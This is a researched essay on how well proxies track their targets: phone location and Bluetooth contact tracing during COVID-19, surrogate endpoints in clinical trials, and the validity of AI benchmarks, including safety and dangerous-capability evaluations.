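The researchers then used the contacts to simulate epidemics of COVID-19, influenza, norovirus and measles. A simulated infectious person could infect only people whom the phone data showed as their contacts at that time. The researchers ran 170,400 simulations, 50 with each participant as the first case for each combination of disease, sensor and distance cut-off. GPS contacts generally led to fewer and smaller outbreaks than contacts from the other sensor. The main exception was the first group at 8 metres, where outbreak sizes did not differ significantly between the two sensors.

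Qian and colleagues could not tell which sensor was more accurate, but they suspected that most of the difference came from contacts that GPS had missed inside large buildings. Such misses were likely because the team discarded any location reading with a stated error above 10 metres and counted a participant with no usable reading as having met nobody. A looser limit would miss fewer real contacts but flag more people who had not been in contact, which was the complaint in Israel.

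Widening the GPS cut-off from 8 to 20 metres made little difference to which participants were at greatest risk in the simulation. Qian and colleagues inferred that GPS could show that a group of people had been in the same place, but not which of them had been close together.

### Finding outbreaks and ordering quarantine

Knowing who was in the same place is enough for some purposes. South Korea passed a law allowing the government to collect location data from people who tested positive. Officials used the data to retrace those people's steps, checked it against card payments and surveillance cameras, and published the routes without names.

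South Korea published patients' routes, so anyone who had been in the same restaurant could decide whether to take a test. They knew things the phone data did not show, such as whether they had stayed for dinner or only collected a takeaway. The country kept its early outbreak small, but it also tested people on a huge scale, so we cannot say how much location data contributed. The published routes also let some neighbours work out who the patients were, and Stanley and Granick worried that fear of humiliation would discourage testing.

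Location is also useful for finding clusters, meaning groups of infections with a common source. Suppose that a town has 1,000 venues and that each attracts 1% of residents on a given day. If ten patients were infected on the same day, the probability that four or more of them had visited a particular venue by coincidence is about two in a million. The probability of this happening at any of the 1,000 venues is about 0.2%. If poor location data merges the venues into groups of three, each attracting 3% of residents, that probability rises to about 5%. Four patients linked to the same group would still give an investigator a good lead, because the investigator can visit all three venues and ask questions. At a busy railway station, it would take more than four patients to suggest a cluster, because more residents pass through it.

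Whether phone location is a good proxy therefore depends on the event it stands for and on how officials will use it. Before ordering someone into quarantine, officials need to know that the person was probably exposed. When they are looking for an outbreak, they only need to know which places are worth investigating, and a mistake may waste no more than an afternoon. The Comptroller wanted Israel's tracers to use the Shin Bet's location data alongside their interviews with patients.

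In March 2021, Israel's Supreme Court ruled six to one that the government could no longer give the service unlimited authority to track phones (Israel's mission in Geneva, *The legality of using surveillance technology*). The judges feared that an emergency measure was becoming permanent. They gave the government until 14 March to restrict tracking to confirmed patients who refused to answer a tracer's questions (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021).

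## What Bluetooth proximity measures, and how it was checked against infections

Most of the official tracing apps of 2020 used Bluetooth instead of location. One phone sends a short-range radio signal and another measures its strength on arrival, so software does not have to estimate distance from two uncertain positions. Signal strength is still only a proxy for distance. But in England and Wales, researchers could compare the app's measurements with later reports of test results, or the lack of them, from millions of users. Hardly anyone had been able to do this with phone location.

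### From a radio beacon to an alert

In May 2020 Apple and Google released Exposure Notification, a shared system on which national health authorities could build their apps. Leith and Farrell describe how it works in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (2020). Each phone generates a random key once a day and derives about 144 identifiers from it, one for every ten minutes. It broadcasts the current identifier about four times a second in a short message called a beacon. The identifiers change too often for a stranger to use them to follow the phone. Other phones listen for beacons only about once every four minutes and store the ones they receive.

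When a user tests positive and agrees to warn others, the phone uploads its recent daily keys to a server. Other phones download those keys, regenerate the identifiers, and look for matches among their stored beacons. Some countries chose a centralised design instead. In that design, according to *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, the central server issues the identifiers and can match each one to a phone number, so health officials receive a list of contacts. The Apple and Google design protects privacy better, but nobody has a list of contacts to follow up, which later made the apps harder to evaluate.

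For each match the phone calculates the *attenuation*, which is the strength the signal lost on the way:

attenuation = transmitted power − received power

Both are in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power. The beacon includes the transmitted power, and the receiving phone applies a correction for its own model. The app then sorts the minutes of contact into bands of attenuation. In June 2020 the Swiss app sent an alert if

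B₁ + 0.5 × B₂ > 15 minutes

where B₁ is the time spent below 50 dB and B₂ the time between 50 and 55 dB. Ten minutes at 48 dB and twelve at 53 dB would give 10 + 6 = 16, enough for an alert, while an hour at 60 dB would count for nothing. Germany's app used the same formula with limits of 55 and 63 dB and a total of ten minutes. Italy's counted every minute below 73 dB equally and required more than 15.

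The app for England and Wales, which belonged to the National Health Service (NHS), used a graded risk score:

risk score = proximity score × duration × infectiousness

Ferretti and colleagues scale this so that 15 minutes at two metres from a patient of standard infectiousness scores 1. The proximity score is constant within one metre and then falls with the square of the distance, so it is four times as high at one metre as at two. A contact scores 2.5 times the standard amount on some days around the start of the patient's symptoms, and zero on days too far from it. The app divided each contact into windows of at most 30 minutes and sent an alert if any single window scored above 1.11. The table shows how long a contact had to last within one window to trigger an alert.

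| Distance | Minutes to an alert, standard infectiousness | Minutes to an alert, high infectiousness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 m or less | 4 | 2 |
| 2 m | 17 | 7 |
| 3 m | no alert | 15 |
| 4 m | no alert | 27 |
| 5 m | no alert | no alert |

Someone who spent eight hours three metres from a patient of standard infectiousness would have received no alert, because each half-hour scored only 0.89, below the alert threshold. The sixteen scores total about 14, but the app did not add them together. This was a flaw in the alert rule, so better Bluetooth measurements would not have fixed it.

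### How a few decibels change the distance

To turn signal strength into distance, engineers use a path-loss formula. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Bluetooth-based Decentralized Contact Tracing in Crowds*, give the version in the app they tested:

signal strength = A − 10 n log₁₀(d)

Here d is the distance in metres, A is the signal strength at one metre, and n describes how quickly the signal fades. The app used n = 2, the value for open space. Solving for the distance gives

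d = 10^((A − signal strength) / (10n))

With n = 2, if A is −60 dB and the phone measures −66 dB, the estimated distance is 10^(6/20), or 2 metres. If somebody's body then weakens the signal by another 10 dB, the estimate rises to 10^(16/20), or 6.3 metres, even though the distance has not changed. In general, an error of e decibels multiplies the estimated distance by 10^(e/20).

| Error | Factor | Two metres, if the signal is too weak | Two metres, if the signal is too strong |
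|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 dB | 1.4 | 2.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 6 dB | 2.0 | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 10 dB | 3.2 | 6.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 20 dB | 10 | 20 m | 0.2 m |

Errors of this size are common. Hsiao and colleagues found that the readings often ranged from 11.3 dB too low to 11.7 dB too high, which made the estimated distance 0.27 to 3.85 times the true one. Some of the error came from the software. When a beacon did not give a usable transmission power, their app assumed −67 dB for A on Android and −57 dB on iPhone, so the iPhone's distance estimate was about three times as long for the same signal.

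Bluetooth is still a closer proxy than location, mainly because its errors grow in proportion to the distance between people, while location errors are about the same size at any distance. When two people are half a metre apart, a location error can be several metres, but a 10 dB error in the Bluetooth signal changes the estimated distance to between 16 centimetres and 1.6 metres, which is still within the two-metre limit. A person 20 metres away would appear to be two metres away only if the signal arrived 20 dB too strong, and obstacles usually weaken it.

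Distant phones may also fail to detect the beacon at all. Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Coronavirus Contact Tracing*, give a rough limit of ten metres. But Nguyen, Luo and Watkins (2020), in *Epidemic Contact Tracing with Smartphone Sensors*, detected phones up to 20 metres away indoors and 30 metres away outdoors, and found it hard to distinguish two metres from six. So a Bluetooth app can easily mistake someone across the room for a close contact, but it is unlikely to flag someone six floors away.

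### Bodies, pockets and walls

In the spring of 2020, Leith and Farrell measured how everyday obstacles affect Bluetooth signal strength. Outdoors, with two phones lying flat, the signal fell steadily as they moved the phones apart. They then put one phone on a table and had a volunteer stand a metre away with the other in a front trouser pocket. The signal was about −60 dB when the volunteer faced the table and about −80 dB when the volunteer faced away. By the path-loss formula, that drop of about 20 dB corresponds to a move from one metre to ten, although the volunteer had only turned round.

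In another test, four people sat around a meeting table. With their phones on the table, the signal was about −65 dB, which correctly indicated that they were close together. With the phones in their pockets, it fell to between −80 and −90 dB, even for people less than a metre apart. When two people walked in single file through Dublin, the signal was nearly the same at one metre apart as at two, mostly because of the angle between the phones. In a supermarket full of metal shelves, the signal was much the same whether they kept close together or two metres apart.

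A plasterboard partition hardly weakened the Bluetooth signal, but a 15-centimetre wall of building blocks reduced it by about 20 dB. Even perfect location data would wrongly flag neighbours in separate flats. Bluetooth will probably leave them out if the wall between them is solid, because a neighbour one metre away will appear to be ten metres away. A solid wall weakens the signal and stops the virus, so Bluetooth partly detects a barrier to infection that location data misses. It does not detect thin office partitions, so two colleagues in adjoining rooms may get alerts about each other.

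The human body weakens the Bluetooth signal between two people standing back to back, who may well also be less likely to infect each other than if they were face to face. Leith and Farrell mention this possibility but say that the data to settle it were lacking. If they are less likely to infect each other, some of what looks like error in the distance estimate is useful information about exposure. But the body can also weaken the signal between two people talking face to face, if one of them has a phone in a back pocket.

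### On a tram, on a bus and in a crowd

Leith and Farrell gave seven volunteers identical Android phones and seated them in a Dublin tram for 15 minutes, then repeated the test twice with the volunteers in different seats. This gave 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them within two metres. They applied the Swiss, German and Italian rules to the measurements. The *true-alert rate* is the share of pairs within two metres that a rule would have flagged, and the *false-alert rate* is the same share for pairs farther apart.

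Leith and Farrell (2021) reported the bus study in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, a companion paper with the same main title. They tested the API in the same way on a parked double-decker, with up to five people at a time and 60 pairs of positions. All the pairs were within two metres, so the study can show missed contacts but not false alerts.

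| Setting | Alert rule | True-alert rate | False-alert rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tram | Swiss | 0% | 0% |
| Tram | German | 9% | 9% |
| Tram | Italian | about 50% | about 50% |
| Tram | Italian, cut to 10 minutes | about 80% | about 80% |
| Bus | Swiss | 0% | not measured |
| Bus | below 70 dB for 15 minutes | 5% | not measured |
| Bus | below 70 dB for 10 minutes | 8% | not measured |

On the tram, the rules triggered alerts about as often for pairs who were far apart as for pairs who were close together. When the true-alert and false-alert rates are equal, an alert carries no information, and its positive predictive value is the share of all pairs who were close together, which was about half on this tram. On a long, crowded tram where one pair in ten was within two metres, nine alerts in ten would be false. The Italian rule caught more contacts only because its 73 dB limit accepted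 nearly every signal these phones could detect, since they could rarely detect a beacon above about 75 dB.

The likely cause is the metal in the tram's walls, floor and ceiling, which reflects radio waves, so the signal does not fade with distance as it does in the open. Along the aisle of the tram, attenuation stayed about the same from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, jumped at the joint between two carriages, and then fell as the phones moved farther apart. On both vehicles, when passengers swapped seats, attenuation between the same two seats often changed by 10 dB because people hold their phones differently.

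These studies were small, and the way they were run probably lowered the true-alert rates. A phone that listens every four minutes gets only about three readings in a 15-minute test, so one weak reading could keep a pair below a 15-minute limit. Google also changed the correction for this phone model between the two studies. Judging by the conversion formulas in the two papers, the same signal produced 12 dB more attenuation on the bus than on the tram, equivalent to a fourfold difference in distance. The bus result therefore probably exaggerates how much later versions missed. But neither problem explains why the tram rules flagged distant passengers as often as near ones.

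Hsiao and colleagues tested a larger group in Taiwan with an app that did not use the Apple and Google system. In the first test, 30 students stood at marked positions in a classroom and on a covered patio. Indoors, the correlation between true and estimated distance was 0.68 when only Android phones ran the app. It fell to 0.26 when 16 iPhones were added, because the phones' signals interfered with one another.

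They then gave the app to 50 of the 216 people at a summer school, while four observers and a video camera recorded who was near whom. Of 67 encounters, the app detected 16 (24%) with a two-metre limit and 19 with no distance limit. Most of the misses therefore happened because the phones had not recorded each other's beacons, rather than because the app misjudged distance. The app recognised only 7.5% of contacts under a 15-minute rule. One member of staff secretly played an infectious person and had 11 encounters of at least five minutes, none of which the app registered as a five-minute contact.

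Some of this was specific to that app. An iPhone with a locked screen often could not exchange beacons directly with another iPhone, a problem that Apple and Google's system removed. The researchers also had to discard 86% of the received messages because of missing or invalid data, and they did not analyse false alerts. The result is still a reason to doubt how well such apps work in crowds, where health authorities most needed help. Over 90 minutes the app eventually recorded 63% of all possible pairs of phones, and Hsiao and colleagues suggest using such apps for coarser questions, such as who was within 20 metres for an hour.

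### Infections among people who received alerts

All these experiments compared Bluetooth with distance, and nobody in them was infectious. The NHS app let researchers compare alerts with infections. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, from 24 September to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million alerts.

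An estimated 6.0% of people who received an alert from the British app went on to report a positive test during quarantine or in the following two weeks. The rate was similar, 6.9%, for close contacts found by manual tracers. In Israel, the rates were about 3.5% for people found by the Shin Bet's tracking and 24% for those found through interviews. Comparing each system with manual tracing in its own country is fairer than comparing 6.0% with 3.5%, because the countries differed in how common the virus was and who could take a test. Measured that way, the British app did much better than the Israeli system. The app also found more people than manual tracing did, about four for each patient who agreed to warn others, compared with 1.8.

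The 6.0% is an estimate because the app's data did not show which alert led to which test. The researchers knew how many alerts went out each day and how many recently alerted users reported a positive test. They used these counts and the usual delay between alert and test to calculate the infection rate that best fitted the daily numbers. Varying their assumptions gave a range of about 5% to 7%.

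*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) compared users who had recently received an alert with users who had not, over the app's whole first year. The alerted users' odds of reporting a positive test were usually more than three times those of the other users. The ratio ranged from 2.4 to a peak of 77 in May 2021.

The ratio was high in May partly because infections were rare, so users without alerts had very little chance of testing positive. It does not show that the app was many times more accurate then than in other months. When the virus is widespread, more people without alerts catch it and the ratio falls, even if the app works as well as before. Kendall and colleagues attribute most of the later fall to this. Testing policy probably mattered too. Until spring 2021, people without symptoms could not get a free laboratory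 test just because they had been near an infected person, and the app began recommending a test after an alert only on 27 April. Some of the May peak may therefore reflect more testing among people with alerts.

Wymant and colleagues also estimated how many cases the app had prevented, in two ways. The first method multiplied the number of alerts, the share of alerted people who had caught the virus, the share of their onward infections that quarantine could still prevent, adherence to quarantine, and the number of later cases that each infection would have started. Adherence was the least certain factor, since one survey found that only 11% of people in quarantine followed the rules properly, while others put adherence above 80%. A middle assumption about adherence gave an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000.

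The second estimate came from comparing neighbouring local authorities that had had similar numbers of cases before the launch. It did not depend on the 6.0% figure or on adherence surveys. Each extra percentage point of the population using the app was associated with about 2.3% fewer cases, which implied that the app had prevented 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000) in a period when about 1.9 million occurred. This method may overstate the app's effect, because people who install a tracing app may also be more careful in other ways. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure probably lay between the two estimates.

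A further check comes from the end of October 2020, when the NHS lowered the app's alert threshold and the number of alerts per patient rose 2.9 times. If the extra alerts had gone to people at no particular risk, they should have prevented few additional cases. In the comparison between neighbouring areas, the estimated effect of each percentage point of app use rose from 1.1% to 2.7%, almost in proportion to the alerts. This is some evidence that the extra alerts reached people at risk, but the estimate for the earlier period was very uncertain (from almost zero to 2.1%), and a national lockdown began at about the same time.

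Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app prevented about one million cases over the whole first year (range 450,000 to 1.4 million). They used a version of the first method, so their estimate depends on similar assumptions about behaviour. Many of the researchers on both papers had advised the government on the app or worked on it. Their results may still be right, but the infection rates after an alert are firmer evidence about the proxy than the totals of prevented cases.

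### Risk scores, hours of contact and positive tests

An infection rate of 6% shows that alerts were better than chance, but not whether a higher risk score meant a higher risk. Ferretti and colleagues could test this with 7 million alerts that the app sent between April 2021 and February 2022. When a user received an alert, the phone sent the server an anonymous record of each window above the threshold. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same records again, marked as coming from someone who had tested positive. The researchers could then match measurements with outcomes without knowing who the users were.

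The share of people reporting a positive test rose steadily with the highest score in any window, in every month and wave of the epidemic. It rose even more clearly with the total score over all windows and the total length of the contact. For the first few hours, each hour of contact added about 1.1 percentage points to the probability of a transmission followed by a reported test. After that, the probability rose more slowly but was still rising after several days of contact.

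A contact may consist of many windows, and some users caught the virus from someone else altogether. To separate these risks, Ferretti and colleagues modelled the probability that a person would *not* report a positive test as

(1 − B) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

Here B is the background risk, the probability of catching the virus elsewhere and reporting it. It is estimated from the rate of positive tests among other app users in the area. P₁ to Pₖ are the probabilities of a reported infection from each window. To remain uninfected, the person has to escape infection from every source, so the probabilities of escape are multiplied.

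The researchers sorted windows into eight groups by score and estimated P separately for each group, without assuming that a higher score meant a higher risk. P turned out to be almost exactly proportional to the score, at 0.3% per unit. For example, someone who spends two hours at two metres from a patient of standard infectiousness has four windows that each score 2 and have a P of 0.6%. If the background risk is 1%, the probability of a reported positive test is 1 − 0.99 × 0.994⁴, or about 3.4%. At the same rate, 15 minutes at two metres, the official threshold, gave only about a 1 in 330 chance of a reported infection.

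The median contact that triggered an alert lasted about 40 minutes, while the median contact that led to a reported infection lasted six hours. Only 18% of those infections came from contacts of an hour or less. Household contacts, defined as people who spent at least eight hours in one day near a patient, made up 6% of contacts but accounted for 41% of transmissions.

The score was therefore a good guide to average risk, but it did not reliably identify which individuals had caught the virus. When the researchers ranked people using only the length of contact and the local background risk, they placed a person who later reported a positive test above one who did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Machine-learning models with many more variables did little better.

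The score worked well even though it was partly derived from Bluetooth distance, and the tram studies found almost no relation between signal and distance. One explanation is that much of the score's success came from measuring duration. A phone can record that another phone stayed nearby for six hours even if each distance estimate is wrong by a factor of three. The errors also partly cancel when researchers average over thousands of contacts with similar scores, though they remain in each person's alert. Trams are an unusually difficult setting, and the NHS app had its own software for processing Bluetooth signals. Finally, the score includes the patient's infectiousness, so some of its success comes from the dates of symptoms rather than Bluetooth. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the score as a whole than for Bluetooth's ability to measure distance.

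### What made the check possible, and what it could not show

Such a check needs a very large number of contacts, because each one's risk of infection is small. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 contacts who scored 1 with 1,000 who scored 2, and the rates of reported infection are 0.3% and 0.6%. They would expect three reported infections in the first group and six in the second, but about one time in five the riskier group would show no more infections than the safer one. With 100,000 people in each group, they would expect 300 and 600, and the riskier group would almost certainly show more.

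If the app had recorded only that it sent an alert, and not a graded score, the researchers could have calculated only one infection rate for everyone. A moderate rate might have come from alerting people in busy places where the virus was common, but a risk that rises with the score is much harder to explain that way. Users could also report a later test through the app, which linked each measurement to an outcome, though an imperfect one.

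The main weakness is that testing and reporting were largely voluntary. British adults had two to three times as many infections in this period as confirmed cases. People who live with a patient may be more likely to take a test than people who sat near one on a train, so under-reporting may not lower all the rates equally. Suppose that 5% of both groups caught the virus, and that 80% of the infected household members and 40% of the infected passengers reported it. The data would show rates of 4% and 2%, and the longer contact would look twice as dangerous. Ferretti and colleagues tested their model against differences in reporting and found that the pattern held, but they acknowledge that these biases could have affected the results.

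Infections caught elsewhere are also difficult to remove completely, because the background risk is an average for a local area, and friends and family often go to the same places. If two flatmates catch the virus at the same party and one tests positive first, the app will record a long contact followed by a second positive test, and the model may count the second infection as transmission between them.

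The app also did not record ventilation, masks or immunity, so the 0.3% is an average over contacts with more and less protection. Low-scoring contacts led to more infections at weekends than on weekdays, perhaps because people met in different settings.

More basically, the data don't show how many exposures the app missed, because phones sent contact records to the server only for windows above the threshold. The 7 million contacts can show how often an alert preceded a positive test, but the study gives no figure for sensitivity. Someone who caught the virus at the far end of a badly ventilated room would appear in the data, if at all, as a user who tested positive without an alert.

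The app's overall sensitivity was low however well Bluetooth worked, because both people in a contact needed the app. Children under 16 could not use it, and it was more popular in rural and better-off areas. If the 28% of people who used it regularly had been spread evenly through the population, only about 8% of contacts (0.28 × 0.28) would have been between two users. In the first three months, 72% of users who tested positive agreed to warn their contacts, which lowers the share of contacts that could have led to a warning to less than 6%. Friends and families often install the same apps, so the real figure was probably higher, but the app still could not have recorded most exposures.

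## How to tell whether a proxy tracks its target

Researchers could check the NHS app's risk score against later positive tests, but few proxies are checked this way. Psychologists have faced this problem for more than a century, since nobody can observe intelligence directly. Medical statisticians face it too, because a trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive. Both professions have standards for deciding when to trust a proxy, and most of those standards apply to AI benchmarks.

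### Construct validity

Psychologists call a quality that they can only infer, such as intelligence, a *construct*. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a *criterion*, which one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers intended.

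A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure. A driving test on empty roads leaves out traffic, so a learner may pass it and still be dangerous in a city. A test's score can also depend on something it is not meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English is partly a reading exam. A biology benchmark might have both faults if it includes no laboratory work and takes points off correct answers that are in the wrong format.

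The same score may support one conclusion and not another. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, which use some of the same techniques. But its Olympiad results don't show human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense and adapting to new situations. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Similarly, Wi-Fi records supported conclusions about which building a phone was in, but not about close contact.

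A broader conclusion from a test score needs more evidence. Suppose a model does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To conclude that it can answer questions of this type, we need to know that the set covers the subjects properly and that the result holds outside the test. To conclude that it would do well in some other task, we need evidence that GPQA scores predict performance in that task, a property psychologists call *predictive validity*. Developers who use a virology score to judge whether a model would help a novice make a weapon assume that the score has predictive validity, whether or not anyone has measured it.

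### When the surrogate improves and patients die

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. It usually changes sooner than the outcome, so the trial can be shorter and smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) warned that many researchers accepted a surrogate only because it was correlated with the outcome. People with nicotine-stained fingers are more likely to get lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains will not protect them. A surrogate works only if a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome.

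The best-known failure of a proxy involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular beats from the lower chambers of the heart had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed those beats. The US regulator approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, though no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

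The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs prevented deaths after a heart attack. It enrolled heart attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate was bound to look good. It then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In the encainide and flecainide comparison, 755 patients took a drug and 743 took a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythm, but there were 43 such deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

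The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that would exclude such a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). In simplified form it is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change the estimated risk of death. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, or the equation would hold for any irrelevant measurement. In CAST the drugs calmed the heartbeat and raised the death rate, so they must have been doing something that the count of irregular beats did not capture. Nobody knew exactly what.

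A surrogate can also predict the effect of one treatment but not another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets, drugs and hormones that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that surrogates often predict which patients will do well, but less often predict which treatments will work.

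For an AI benchmark, Z is whatever changed the model. Suppose two models both score 60% on a virology test, one after broad training in biology and the other after drilling on thousands of similar questions. If 30% of volunteers complete a harmless laboratory task with the first model and 15% with the second, the score fails Prentice's criterion. It can also fail when a developer lowers the score by removing virology papers from the training data. The danger may fall much less than the score, because a user could paste the missing papers into the conversation.

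Few surrogates can pass this test, because a researcher would have to rule out every other way the treatment might affect the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial designers, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Prentice's equation is more useful as a question to ask about a benchmark than as a standard to enforce.

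Researchers can also reject a surrogate too quickly. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials that used the number of cancers found at an advanced stage as a surrogate for deaths. The trials detected an effect on advanced cancers 76% of the time and an effect on deaths only 37% of the time. A trial that finds a change in the surrogate but none in deaths may simply have been too small. Likewise, if a small study finds that a high-scoring model gives volunteers no clear advantage, it may have had too few volunteers to detect one.

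### What a gain on one step is worth

Most dangerous-capability tests cover one step of a longer project, so it matters how much a gain on one step adds to the whole. If the steps are independent, as in the earlier example of a ten-step project, their success rates multiply to give the chance of end-to-end success, P:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model that raises one rate from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies P by four, whatever the other rates are. But the number of extra successes depends heavily on the other rates, as these invented figures show.

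| Rate on the step the model helps with | Combined rate on all other steps | End-to-end success | Ratio | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% → 8% | 4 | 600 |
| 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.02% → 0.08% | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.1 | 9% → 10% | 1.11 | 100 |
| 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.09% → 0.10% | 1.11 | 1 |

Whether six extra successes in 10,000 attempts are negligible depends on how many people try and how much damage one success would do.

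If people already succeed at a step 90% of the time without AI, even a model that makes that step certain can raise the overall success rate by only 11% in relative terms (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). A high benchmark score on that step is therefore almost irrelevant to uplift. Evaluators need to know how often people fail at each step without help, which they can't learn by testing only models.

Repeated attempts also shrink the gain. Someone who succeeds 20% of the time and can try five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of succeeding at least once. At 80% per attempt, the chance is nearly 100%. The model then multiplies the chance of getting past the step by about 1.5, instead of by four as with a single attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can tell when one has failed, which a novice often cannot.

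In practice the steps are rarely independent, mainly because people differ in skill. Suppose a project has four steps. Half the volunteers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a completion rate of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true rate is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2, or about 33%, and nearly everyone who finishes is skilled.

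Suppose that a model raises the unskilled volunteers' success on step one from 10% to 70% and does nothing for the skilled. The share of all volunteers who finish rises only from 32.81% to 32.84%, because nearly everyone the model helped fails a later step. Yet average success on step one rises from 50% to 80%, which would mean 60% more finishers if the two rose in proportion. If a second model raised the unskilled volunteers to 70% on all four steps, about 45% of the whole group would finish. A test of step one alone would give the same result for both models.

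The quality of one step's output can also affect success at the next. An evaluator who tests step two separately will probably supply good starting material, while a person doing the whole project must use what they made in step one. If 80% of volunteers complete step one, and they succeed at step two 80% of the time with the evaluator's material but 30% of the time with their own, then 24% complete both steps, although multiplying the success rates from the separate tests would give 64%.

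### How well AI benchmarks meet these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in AI benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78% had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% had any evidence of validity, and 31% had been compared with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

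Some faults in a benchmark are easy to miss. If it reuses a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score will not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Models also did markedly worse on new questions resembling a popular set of school mathematics problems than on the originals, probably because their training data included some of the originals.

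The review covers conference papers up to 2024. It leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which include many of the dangerous-capability evaluations. Its percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement, since only one expert read most of the papers closely, and agreement was moderate on those that two experts read. Still, the papers had all passed peer review, and there is no obvious reason to expect company tests published without it to be better.

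*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance, 79% relied mainly on a pass-or-fail rate, and 68% used a single exchange with the model. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

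A pass-or-fail rate also leaves out how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common. This gives estimates of about 11 answered requests per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts, which may be optimistic.

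Both reviews judged benchmarks by their design. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others on the same subject, and sometimes ranked the models in opposite orders.

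Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two tests' rankings as a shared subject was. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-form refusal tests.

When Desai and colleagues ranked models by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, the ranking matched those from reasoning tests more closely than those from other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

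Two good safety benchmarks may agree only weakly, because "safety" covers several things and each benchmark may measure a different one. Even a good test of dangerous biology knowledge will probably track general ability to some extent, since a more capable model may well be more dangerous. But if the test ranks models in the same order as an ordinary science exam, it adds little, and a developer cannot use it to argue that a model is strong in general but weak in dangerous biology.

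### Measuring how similar a safe task is to a dangerous one

Since evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose safe tasks that should predict performance on dangerous ones. They describe each task by 18 numbers covering the thinking, knowledge, resources and risks involved, and use a formula to calculate how similar two tasks are from these numbers. Before relying on a safe task, researchers would have to show that uplift on it predicts uplift on other tasks within a set range of similarity.

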